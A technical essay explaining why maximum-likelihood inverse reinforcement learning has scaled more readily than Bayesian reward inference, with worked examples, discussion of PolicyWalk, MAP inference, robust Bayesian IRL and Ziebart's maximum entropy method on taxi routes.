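# Why maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning scales more easily than Bayesian reward inference

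## Two ways to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes that function as given and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers use IRL where people can show a task more easily than they can specify it. For instance, most adults can drive a car, but few could write a formula that scores every stretch of driving correctly. Biologists have also used IRL to study animal behaviour.

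A maximum-likelihood IRL method returns a single reward function, the one under which the observed behaviour is most probable. A Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, which also gives a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Both approaches date from the late 2000s, but they have had very unequal success since. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL work in robotics, autonomous driving and Google Maps navigation generally learns only a point estimate, a single reward function with no distribution around it. Earlier Bayesian methods were mostly limited to finite sets of states or continuous spaces with a handful of dimensions.

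### States, rewards and Q-values

Nearly all of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward with each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy maximises expected return.

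The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Q-values stand on both sides, so an algorithm that starts from a reward function has to solve for them. That computation, from a reward to the Q-values or the policy it implies, is the forward solve.

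For a small MDP with known transitions, value iteration can solve the forward problem. It starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state and action. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so convergence can be slow when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold can take about 460 passes over the table. When there are too many states to list, or the transition probabilities are unknown, solving the forward problem usually requires its own reinforcement learning run.

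A demonstration is a record of the action a demonstrator chose in each state they visited. In IRL, the learner must infer the reward function from a set of demonstrations. The learner is given the rest of the MDP, though sometimes without the transition probabilities.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's introductory essay *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal under this reward, so it is always a solution.

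Several plausible rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the founding work on the Bayesian approach, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe an MDP of four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one of them, s1. The demonstrator's action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and on to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s1, s2 or s3 would explain this behaviour. Watching for longer does not settle which explanation is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

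Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes the optimal policy. But Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that many other differences between reward functions do change it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. Two reward functions might assign the same rewards on every dry road in a set of driving records but different rewards on ice. A method that returns only one of them does not show that the other is also consistent with the records.

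### Two models of the demonstrator

To compare rewards by probability, a method needs a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would act. The usual models allow the demonstrator to make mistakes, but make a mistake less likely the more reward it loses. If the model assumed perfect optimality, any mistake would have probability zero, so a single one would rule out the true reward.

Ramachandran and Amir used what the literature now calls a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

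P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. Most later Bayesian work has kept this model.

Work on maximum likelihood more often assumes maximum causal entropy, a framework that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced. Here the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the action choices are. The bonus changes the Bellman equation in one place, where a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum over actions:

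V_soft(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)),

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′).

The demonstrator then picks action a with probability exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). Computing these soft Q-values also requires a forward solve, again by soft value iteration. The word "causal" means that each action depends only on past states, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains in applying the principle to very large populations of agents.

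The two models can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Suppose a demonstrator stands at a fork where the left path leads to a room with one exit and the right path to a room with two. Every exit yields a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. Both paths have a Q-value of 1, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each half the time. The right path has a soft Q-value of 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, because the demonstrator can randomise between the two exits, so a maximum causal entropy demonstrator goes right two-thirds of the time. It is not obvious which model describes people better.

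Mathematically, either model can be used with either kind of inference. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) stress in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian framework accepts any demonstrator model, with each model giving a different likelihood. So the choice of model cannot by itself explain why one family of methods scaled and the other did not.

Both models are also much simpler than human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL work assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while behavioural research finds that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic and that they are often sensitive to risk. If the demonstrator model is wrong, a Bayesian posterior can be narrow and still sit around the wrong reward.

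### One choice, ten trials

The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the demonstrations if that reward were the true one. Under either model, it is a product of action probabilities, with one factor for each recorded choice. Transition probabilities contribute only a factor that does not depend on the reward. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward, or the reward parameters, that makes this product largest.

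Bayesian inference adds a prior, p(r), which expresses how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the demonstrations D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D).

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward at the peak of the posterior. It uses a prior but is still a point estimate.

A single decision is enough to show how these quantities differ. Take one state, two actions A and B, and an episode that ends after one choice, which is the setting that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat under the name of the bandit model. With no future to consider, the Q-value of an action is just its reward, and so is the soft Q-value. The two demonstrator models coincide if β = 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the choice probabilities as they were, so the only unknown is d,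 the reward advantage of A over B. The demonstrator picks A with probability

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Now suppose the demonstrator chooses A in 8 of 10 trials. The likelihood is σ(d)⁸ (1 − σ(d))², and it peaks where the predicted frequency of A equals the observed one, at σ(d) = 0.8, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The recorded choices have a probability of about 0.0067 at this value and about 0.00098 at d = 0, where the demonstrator is indifferent. The ratio is about seven, which is only modest evidence for ln 4 over indifference.

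For the Bayesian version, take a standard normal prior on d, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

8 ln σ(d) + 2 ln(1 − σ(d)) − d²/2.

Setting its slope to zero gives 8 − 10σ(d) = d, whose solution is about d = 0.90. This MAP estimate is well below the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.39, and it lowers the predicted frequency of A from 0.80 to 0.71. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe this as the general role of a prior, which softens the effect of a finite dataset. With 80 choices of A in 100 trials, the maximum-likelihood estimate would stay the same, while the MAP estimate would rise to about 1.31.

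The posterior also has a width. A normal approximation at the peak uses the curvature there, 1 + 10 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 3.06. The standard deviation is one over the square root of that, about 0.57. The same approximation gives a chance of about 6 per cent that d is negative, meaning that the demonstrator prefers B and happened to produce a misleading run of choices. Neither point estimate provides this probability, which may be the most useful number for someone deciding whether to ask for more demonstrations.

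### Counting the work

With one unknown, even the full posterior takes little compute. We can evaluate the likelihood at 10 values of d, multiply each result by the prior, and rescale the products to sum to one. At 10 values per unknown, two unknowns need a grid of 100 points, and ten need 10 billion. Ten is a small number of reward parameters. Ramachandran and Amir gave every state its own reward, in test MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states.

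In the bandit example, each likelihood evaluation is a line of arithmetic. When a choice has consequences beyond one step, the likelihood depends on Q-values, so each evaluation requires a forward solve. Even at a millisecond per solve, which is possible only for a small MDP, 10 billion solves would take one processor about 116 days.

Finding a peak of the likelihood takes far less computation. Gleave and Toyer describe the basic maximum causal entropy algorithm as a loop that runs soft value iteration for the current reward, takes one step along the gradient of the likelihood, and repeats until the reward settles. Each forward solve gives the gradient for all the parameters at once, so a search of 500 steps takes 500 forward solves, and adding a parameter does not multiply that number by ten.

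Bayesian reward inference takes more computation than maximum likelihood because it estimates the full posterior distribution over rewards rather than only its peak. The prior itself adds little work, since a MAP estimate adds only one term to the quantity being maximised and the same kind of search can find it.

Practical Bayesian methods don't evaluate a full grid of rewards, so the grid overstates how much computation they need. The original approach used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by a random walk whose long-run visits follow the posterior, so it spends little time among implausible rewards. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) say this approach may need thousands of forward solves. That is far fewer than billions, and not vastly more than a gradient search might use. Much then depends on how much computation each solve takes and whether an approximate solve is good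 enough.

### The claim in 2022

Gleave and Toyer wrote in their primer that Bayesian IRL "is difficult to scale" and that researchers had so far demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs. But algorithms from the maximum causal entropy family, they wrote, had reached high-dimensional environments. They cited Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, which learned rewards in gridworlds (maps of square cells) from pixel observations, and two later methods, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, which had scaled to continuous control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

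This seems a fair description of the literature in 2022, with one partial exception. In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar applied an approximate Bayesian method to control tasks with continuous states, although it kept only a point estimate of the Q-values. The claim is weaker as an explanation. The primer classes guided cost learning and adversarial IRL as approximations that work without a model of the environment's dynamics, so they differ from the early Bayesian samplers in more than returning a single reward. The examples alone cannot show how much of the advantage came from estimating a single reward and how much came from the approximations.

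Work since 2024 has considerably narrowed the gap in scale between maximum-likelihood and Bayesian IRL. In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues ran an MCMC method on three control tasks with continuous states, including landing a simulated spacecraft. In August 2026 Bajgar and colleagues reported the first Bayesian IRL training from raw pixels, on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. Two Atari games are still a much smaller problem than route-finding across Google Maps.

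## Sampling the posterior and taking only its peak: PolicyWalk (2007) and MAP inference (2011)

PolicyWalk, the first Bayesian IRL algorithm, comes with a proof that it samples efficiently under certain conditions. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim kept its prior and likelihood but used a gradient search to look for the single most probable reward, which ran much faster. The two algorithms therefore allow a fairly clean comparison between averaging over rewards and choosing one.

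### How PolicyWalk takes a step

Ramachandran and Amir treat a reward function as a vector R with one number for each of the N states in a finite MDP. They assume known transition probabilities and multiply the prior by the Boltzmann likelihood to get the posterior p(R | D), up to a constant. PolicyWalk moves in small steps and tracks the optimal policy as it goes, which avoids many of the forward solves that this likelihood requires. It confines R to a grid of spacing δ and proceeds as follows.

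1. Pick a random starting vector R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of every state under the current policy and switching each state to its best action.
2. Pick a neighbour R̃ of R at random. A neighbour differs from R by δ in the reward of one state.
3. Compute the Q-values that the old policy π would have under R̃.
4. Compare the actions. If no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the one π prescribes, π is still optimal for R̃. Otherwise run policy iteration again, starting from π.
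5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, p(R̃ | D) / p(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Step 3 takes little computation because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. In matrix form, V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under π. While π stays the same, the algorithm can reuse the inverse matrix, and changing one reward by δ adds δ times one column of that matrix to V. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

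The rule in step 5 always accepts a move to a reward with higher posterior probability and sometimes accepts a move to one with lower probability. It uses only the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so p(D), which would require an integral over all rewards to compute, cancels.

Ramachandran and Amir then average the samples. They prove that an optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss of value over the posterior. This again follows from linearity, because a fixed policy's expected value over many rewards equals its value under their mean. If the goal is only to find a good policy, all the samples are therefore used to compute a single vector, the mean reward.

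### The rapid-mixing theorem and its conditions

A Markov chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps it needs to approach its long-run distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Proofs of rapid mixing are rare, but Ramachandran and Amir give one for PolicyWalk that applies when the prior is uniform over the cube in which every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The chain then comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

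The proof uses an earlier result about densities that are nearly log-concave. A log-concave density has a single hill, so a random walk has no valleys to cross. The posterior over rewards can depart from this shape, and Ramachandran and Amir bound the departure by

b = 2βN Rmax / (1 − γ).

The number of steps in the earlier result grows with exp(2b). Setting Rmax to 1/N cancels the N in b, so exp(2b) no longer depends on N, but it can still be enormous. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, b is 20 and exp(2b) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The real chain may mix far sooner than this upper bound, but the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time.

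The limit on reward size also means that, in effect, the theorem guarantees rapid mixing for large MDPs only when the demonstrator chooses almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir say the limit is not really a restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It does, but the demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on β times the Q-values, which shrink along with the rewards. With 100 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 0.01, no Q-value can be larger than 0.1 in size, so two actions differ by at most 0.2, and a demonstrator with two actions picks the better one at most 55 per cent of the time. Raising β a hundredfold would make the demonstrator competent again, but it would also raise b from 20 to 2,000.

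The proof is also limited because it bounds a sum with one term per state, whereas the likelihood has one factor per recorded choice. If the demonstrations are much longer than N steps, b grows with their length, so extra data weakens the guarantee. The proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. This seems harmless, since restoring the denominator at most doubles b.

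The theorem also covers only uniform priors, but Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for MDPs in which most states have negligible rewards.

### What the 2007 experiments measured

Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm on randomly generated MDPs with up to 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect demonstrators. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped somewhat short of the optimum. The other looked only k steps ahead. With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk produced rewards closer to the true ones and policies that lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir call both improvements substantial.

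Ramachandran and Amir also tested an informative prior on simulated adventure games, in which an agent collects treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. Neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For example, the reward for picking up a treasure chest hardly depends on whether a door is locked. An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, expresses this correlation, and it did significantly better than a uniform or a Gaussian prior.

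The paper doesn't report running times or the number of samples used for these results, so it is hard to tell how well the chain had converged at 1,000 states. A sample mean can be a useful estimate even when the chain has explored only part of the posterior. The only check of the whole distribution used an MDP with 16 states, where the sampled rewards closely matched the set of rewards that had led to the same demonstration.

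### Where the time goes

The running time of a sampler like PolicyWalk is a product of four factors:

time = effective samples wanted × proposals per effective sample × forward solves per proposal × time per solve.

The number of effective samples needed depends on the precision the user wants and hardly at all on the number of rewards. A hundred independent draws locate the mean of each reward to within about a tenth of its posterior standard deviation, whether there are 10 rewards or 1,000. PolicyWalk needs at most one forward solve per proposal, and its optimality check often lets it do a faster update instead. The time per solve grows with the number of states under any inference method. Evaluating a policy exactly by elimination takes on the order of N³ operations for N states, or about a billion for 1,000 states.

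The remaining factor is the number of proposals per effective sample, which a gradient search does not have. As Bajgar and colleagues explain, a large random jump usually lands somewhere improbable, so the sampler rejects it, while a small jump produces a sample tightly correlated with the last one. The ten-trial example from the previous section, whose posterior peaked at d = 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.57, shows both problems. From the peak, the chain accepts a step of 0.1 more than 98 per cent of the time. But a random walk's distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the chain takes about 32 such steps to drift one standard deviation. A step of 3 would cross the whole posterior, but the chain would accept it at most about once in 20,000 attempts.

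With one unknown, a step size between these extremes works well, but more unknowns require more proposals. PolicyWalk changes one reward per proposal, so with 1,000 states each reward is changed once every 1,000 proposals on average, and changing each one 32 times takes about 32,000 proposals. Changing all the rewards at once doesn't avoid the problem. Their effects on the log posterior add up, so to keep the acceptance rate up, the step in each reward has to shrink roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rewards. A random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many to cover the same distance, so the number of proposals again grows in proportion to the number of rewards.

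If each proposal takes a millisecond and each effective sample needs 32,000 proposals, drawing 100 effective samples would take nearly an hour. A gradient search of 500 steps, at a millisecond per step, would take half a second. These estimates assume independent rewards and a single peak. Strong correlations or several separate peaks would slow the random walk further.

A sampler can avoid small steps by drawing each proposed reward independently from the prior. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) does this in a model that generalises PolicyWalk's and also infers the rationality coefficient β. However, each proposal needs a new policy, and most proposals are rejected once the demonstrations are informative. If the data halve the plausible range of each of 20 independent rewards, a draw from the prior falls in the plausible region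 about once in a million attempts.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a better remedy. It uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose samples that are far away but still probable. Bajgar and colleagues added it to PolicyWalk and collected 1,000 samples on a gridworld of nine states, compared with a million from the original version, whose samples were much more correlated. They also found that the original's time per effective sample climbs steeply as the grid grows. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a learner that chooses where to request the next demonstration, used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals on one of its three environments. Across all three, the learner's samplers ran for 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more, keeping every other sample to reduce correlation, and restarted from scratch after each new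 demonstration. Gradients reduce the number of proposals, but each Hamiltonian proposal takes several small steps guided by the gradient, and each step needs its own forward solve if the chain moves through rewards.

### Climbing to the peak

Choi and Kim look for the highest point of the same posterior. Q-values contain a maximum over actions, which can create kinks, but they show that these kinks hinder the search very little. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, and the optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex.

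Suppose one policy is worth 1 + r and another 2r, where r is a reward parameter. The optimal value is the larger of the two, so its slope is 1 when r is below 1 and 2 when r is above 1. At r = 1 the policies tie and the curve has a kink, with no unique slope. Any number from 1 to 2 is a subgradient there, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve at that point and never rises above it. Ties like this take up no volume in the space of rewards, so the optimal values are differentiable almost everywhere, and a search that lands on a kink can use the slope of either policy.

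Away from a kink, the derivatives of a policy's values are the entries of (I − γT)⁻¹, the same matrix that PolicyWalk uses. Solving the MDP once and inverting one matrix therefore gives the posterior's slope with respect to every reward. The search takes a step uphill, checks whether a policy it has already computed is optimal for the new reward, and solves the MDP again only if none is. This caching made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The log posterior is not concave in general, so the search may stop at a local peak.

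Choi and Kim also show that several earlier IRL algorithms are equivalent to MAP estimation with particular priors and likelihoods. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, corresponds to a uniform prior, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is a special case of the MAP estimate.

Their main experiments used gridworlds of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells. The cells in each square block shared a reward weight, so the number of unknown weights could vary while the number of states stayed fixed. Each learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps. The table shows how much value the learned policy lost relative to the demonstrator's, averaged over ten training sets. The columns for the mean use PolicyWalk's sampler, and the columns for the MAP estimate use the same likelihood.

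| Grid | Reward weights | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | not available | 0.40 | not available | 1.06 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | not available | 0.87 | not available | 2.17 |

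Choi and Kim do not say why the sampler has no results at 576 and 1,024 weights, but their timings suggest that it was too slow. It took much longer to converge than the gradient search because it needed many more iterations and had to solve an MDP for a new reward in each. The gap widened when the number of weights rose from 36 to 144, and the time per solve can't explain this because the grid was the same in both cases.

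The MAP estimate took less computation to find than the mean throughout, but their claim about its accuracy is less secure. They write that it was consistently better than the mean, both in the value of the policy and in the distance from the true weights. This holds in every case with a Gaussian prior, the distribution that had generated the weights. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth than the mean's in all four comparable cases, and at 64 weights the MAP policy also lost more value.

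A second experiment simulated a car race with 3,150 states but only five weights. One demonstrator liked high speed and reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average. The policy from the MAP estimate took 24.8 steps, and the policy from the posterior mean took 33.0. For a slower, more careful demonstrator, both methods recovered suitable weights.

### Whether the posterior mean misleads

Choi and Kim also argue against the posterior mean because it averages over all rewards, including infinitely many that would make the demonstrator's behaviour suboptimal, so the policy it implies can contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states, s1 to s5. Action a1 moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a2 always returns to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 at s1, 1 at s5 and zero in between. With γ = 0.9, a1 is optimal in every state. The learner sees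 the optimal action in every state and has to estimate only the rewards of s1 and s5.

When Choi and Kim centre a Gaussian prior on the true reward values, the optimal policy for the posterior mean wrongly takes a2 at s1, while the MAP reward gives the correct policy. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean leads to the wrong action at both s1 and s2, and the MAP reward again gives the correct policy.

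Solving the Bellman equation for this chain shows that, if a blocked move at either end leaves the demonstrator in place, a1 is optimal at s1 only when the reward there is less than about 0.26 times the reward at s5. Choi and Kim restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1, and only about 13 per cent of that square fits the behaviour. The restriction also shifts the prior's mean. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has a mean of about 0.47 when centred on 0.1 and truncated to this range, and about 0.54 when centred on 1. The prior therefore peaks exactly at the true rewards but has a mean far from them, which favours the MAP estimate. This does not explain the result with the uniform prior.

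The example also depends on weak evidence. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. The posterior mean can fall outside this set only because the Boltzmann model leaves considerable probability on rewards under which the demonstrator made mistakes. More demonstrations of the same behaviour would reduce that probability.

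Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the mean still holds in this example. If the posterior is right, the policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss, even where it departs from what the demonstrator did. They also argued against using the peak, because posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks and the highest one may not represent the distribution well. The choice between mean and peak then depends on how much one trusts the demonstrator model, and a five-state chain cannot settle that.

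### A Bayesian model with point estimates in MuJoCo

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) use a prior without sampling from the posterior. They work offline, from recorded data and without access to the real environment, and infer both the expert's reward function and the expert's own model of the dynamics, meaning what the expert believes each action will lead to.

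Without a prior these two unknowns are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues prove that for any alternative dynamics there is a change in the reward that leaves all the Q-values as they were. Their prior therefore favours experts with accurate beliefs. It is proportional to

exp(λ Σ ln P̂(s′ | s, a)),

where P̂ is the expert's model, the sum runs over the recorded transitions, and λ sets how accurate the learner takes the expert to be. This is an unusual prior, since it depends on the recorded data. In practice it works as a weight on how well the dynamics model fits.

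A large λ has the useful side effect of requiring the policy to perform well under pessimistic assumptions. The model is kept close to the data where there are recorded transitions, but elsewhere training pushes it towards dynamics in which the learned policy does badly. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, agents' models predicted impossible diagonal moves towards the goal when λ was very small, and a larger λ reduced the number of these.

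This method produces point estimates of the reward and the dynamics, not distributions over them. Wei and colleagues say they look for a MAP estimate, and that approximating the full posterior would be feasible with existing methods. The reward is a single neural network, and the prior in the formula above does not include it. The appendix to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists a small penalty on large network weights and a cap of ±10 on the reward, which act as mild regularisation. The dynamics model is an ensemble of seven networks, and the simulations use the best five. The algorithm treats the ensemble as one equally weighted mixture and adjusts its parameters to raise a single objective, so the networks are not samples from a posterior over dynamics.

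Wei and colleagues trained simulated robots to run and hop in MuJoCo, using ten expert trajectories and a larger set of other recorded transitions. They tested three robots with three datasets each. At least one of their two algorithms beat the existing methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the remaining setting, a maximum-likelihood method, ML-IRL, was clearly better. The prior seems to have produced a competitive method without preventing it from scaling.

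### Is averaging the expensive part?

Choi and Kim's timings are the best evidence that averaging, rather than the prior, takes up the time, because both methods used the same prior, likelihood and MDP. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) supports the claim about the prior. It puts a Gaussian prior on the reward of every state and finds the MAP estimate by convex quadratic programming, a routine kind of optimisation, provided the whole MDP fits in memory. The Boltzmann likelihood doesn't require sampling either. In an appendix, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) derives a gradient update for it, called "Bayesian IRL", with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as the forward solve. The update improves one set of reward parameters and involves no posterior.

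The heavy computation comes from exploring a continuous space of rewards, with a forward solve at nearly every point, rather than from averaging itself. Averaging can take much less computation over a finite set of candidate rewards. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses such a set and computes the posterior probability of each candidate directly. With 50 candidates, this takes 50 forward solves, after which each new demonstration needs only multiplication and rescaling. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) runs MCMC and then takes either the mean or the MAP reward from the same samples, so choosing the MAP reward saves no computation.

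Using a point estimate alone doesn't explain the step from gridworlds to MuJoCo. Choi and Kim returned a point estimate, but they solved each MDP exactly, and their largest problem had 3,150 states. Wei and colleagues reached continuous control by also giving up exact MDP solutions. Their algorithm improves the policy with gradient steps inside the learned dynamics model and updates the reward before the policy is fully optimal.

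A random-walk sampler cannot take that shortcut so easily, because its acceptance rule compares the probability of the entire dataset under two rewards. Suppose an approximate solve gets the difference in log-probability between the two rewards wrong by 0.01 per recorded choice, always in the same direction. Over the 500 choices in Choi and Kim's gridworld data, the acceptance ratio would be off by a factor of about 150. A gradient search with the same error per choice would step in a slightly wrong direction, and later steps could correct this as the policy improved.

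## Maximum entropy IRL on taxi routes (2008)

A year after PolicyWalk, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University fitted a reward function to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008). Their road network had over 300,000 states, about 300 times as many as PolicyWalk's largest test problem. They used a model of the demonstrator whose likelihood has a simple gradient and, on a road network, no local maxima below the global maximum.

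### Probabilities for whole routes

The model assigns a probability to each complete route. Every state s has a vector of features f_s, such as miles of interstate or a left turn, and its reward is θ·f_s, where θ is a vector of weights. Adding up the features along a route ζ gives its feature counts f_ζ, so the return of the route is θ·f_ζ, without discounting. The probability of the route is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ′).

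The sum runs over all possible routes ζ′, and Z(θ) is the normalising term. Routes with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return makes a route about 2.7 times as probable.

The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over routes match the average feature counts of the demonstrated routes, and some of them favour particular routes in ways the features don't explain. The principle is to choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages imply.

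Ziebart and colleagues prefer this model to the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL because the Boltzmann model has label bias. As at the fork in the first section, a Boltzmann-rational driver chooses equally good options with equal probability, no matter how many routes each one leads to. A route's probability therefore depends on where the forks are, so it can differ on the return trip. The route model avoids this, but because it counts routes, its probabilities depend on how the map is drawn. If a mapmaker redraws one of two equally good roads as two parallel roads, the pair gets a combined probability of two-thirds, up from a half for the single road.

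### Deriving the gradient

Let f̃ be the average feature counts of the demonstrated routes. The average log-likelihood per route is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second, the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, and each term exp(θ·f_ζ) in Z has the derivative f_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ). Therefore

∇ ln Z(θ) = Σ f_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ) = Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ.

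This is the average of the feature counts that the model expects under the current weights. The whole gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ,

or the observed features minus the expected ones. If the taxi drivers average six miles of interstate per trip and the current weights predict four, the gradient for the interstate weight is 2 and the search raises that weight. In the ten-trial example from the first section, the gradient per trial is 0.8 − σ(d), which is 0.3 at d = 0 and vanishes at d = ln 4.

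Where the likelihood peaks, the learner's expected feature counts match the observed ones. Since the return is linear in the features, the learner's expected return then equals the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. Doing as well as the taxi drivers on the same trips therefore doesn't require identifying their true reward. The guarantee does not extend to a different road network, where two sets of weights that fit the old trips equally well may lead to different routes.

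### One backward pass and one forward pass

The formula contains a sum over all routes, and the number of routes grows exponentially with route length. On a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, there are about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, but only 441 intersections. Many routes share the same stretches, so the algorithm can compute the sum one intersection at a time.

The backward pass starts at the destination, where it sets Z_s to 1. For every other state it adds up, over the available actions, the exponential of the reward times the Z of the next state. The result, Z_s, is the summed weight of all routes from s to the destination. An action's share of that sum is its probability. The forward pass then starts at the origin with probability 1, spreads it through the network according to these action probabilities, and records D_s, the expected number of visits to each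 state. The gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ D_s f_s,

where the sum now runs over states. The backward pass is a forward solve, since ln Z_s is the soft value V_soft(s) with a discount factor of 1.

Both passes use only the total reward of each state, so they take the same time whether that total combines 22 features or 1,000. Each extra feature adds one weighted sum over the visits. Estimating the gradient by changing one weight at a time would take 23 backward passes for 22 weights and 1,001 for 1,000. Getting the whole gradient from one pair of passes is the main computational advantage over a random walk such as PolicyWalk's.

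### Why the search has a single peak to find

The first term of L(θ) is linear in θ. The second derivatives of ln Z(θ) form the covariance matrix of the feature counts, and a variance cannot be negative, so ln Z(θ) is convex. Subtracting it from a linear term makes L(θ) concave, so a gradient search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Ziebart and colleagues warn that Boltzmann likelihoods can produce harder optimisation problems with several local optima, a difficulty Choi and Kim faced in their search.

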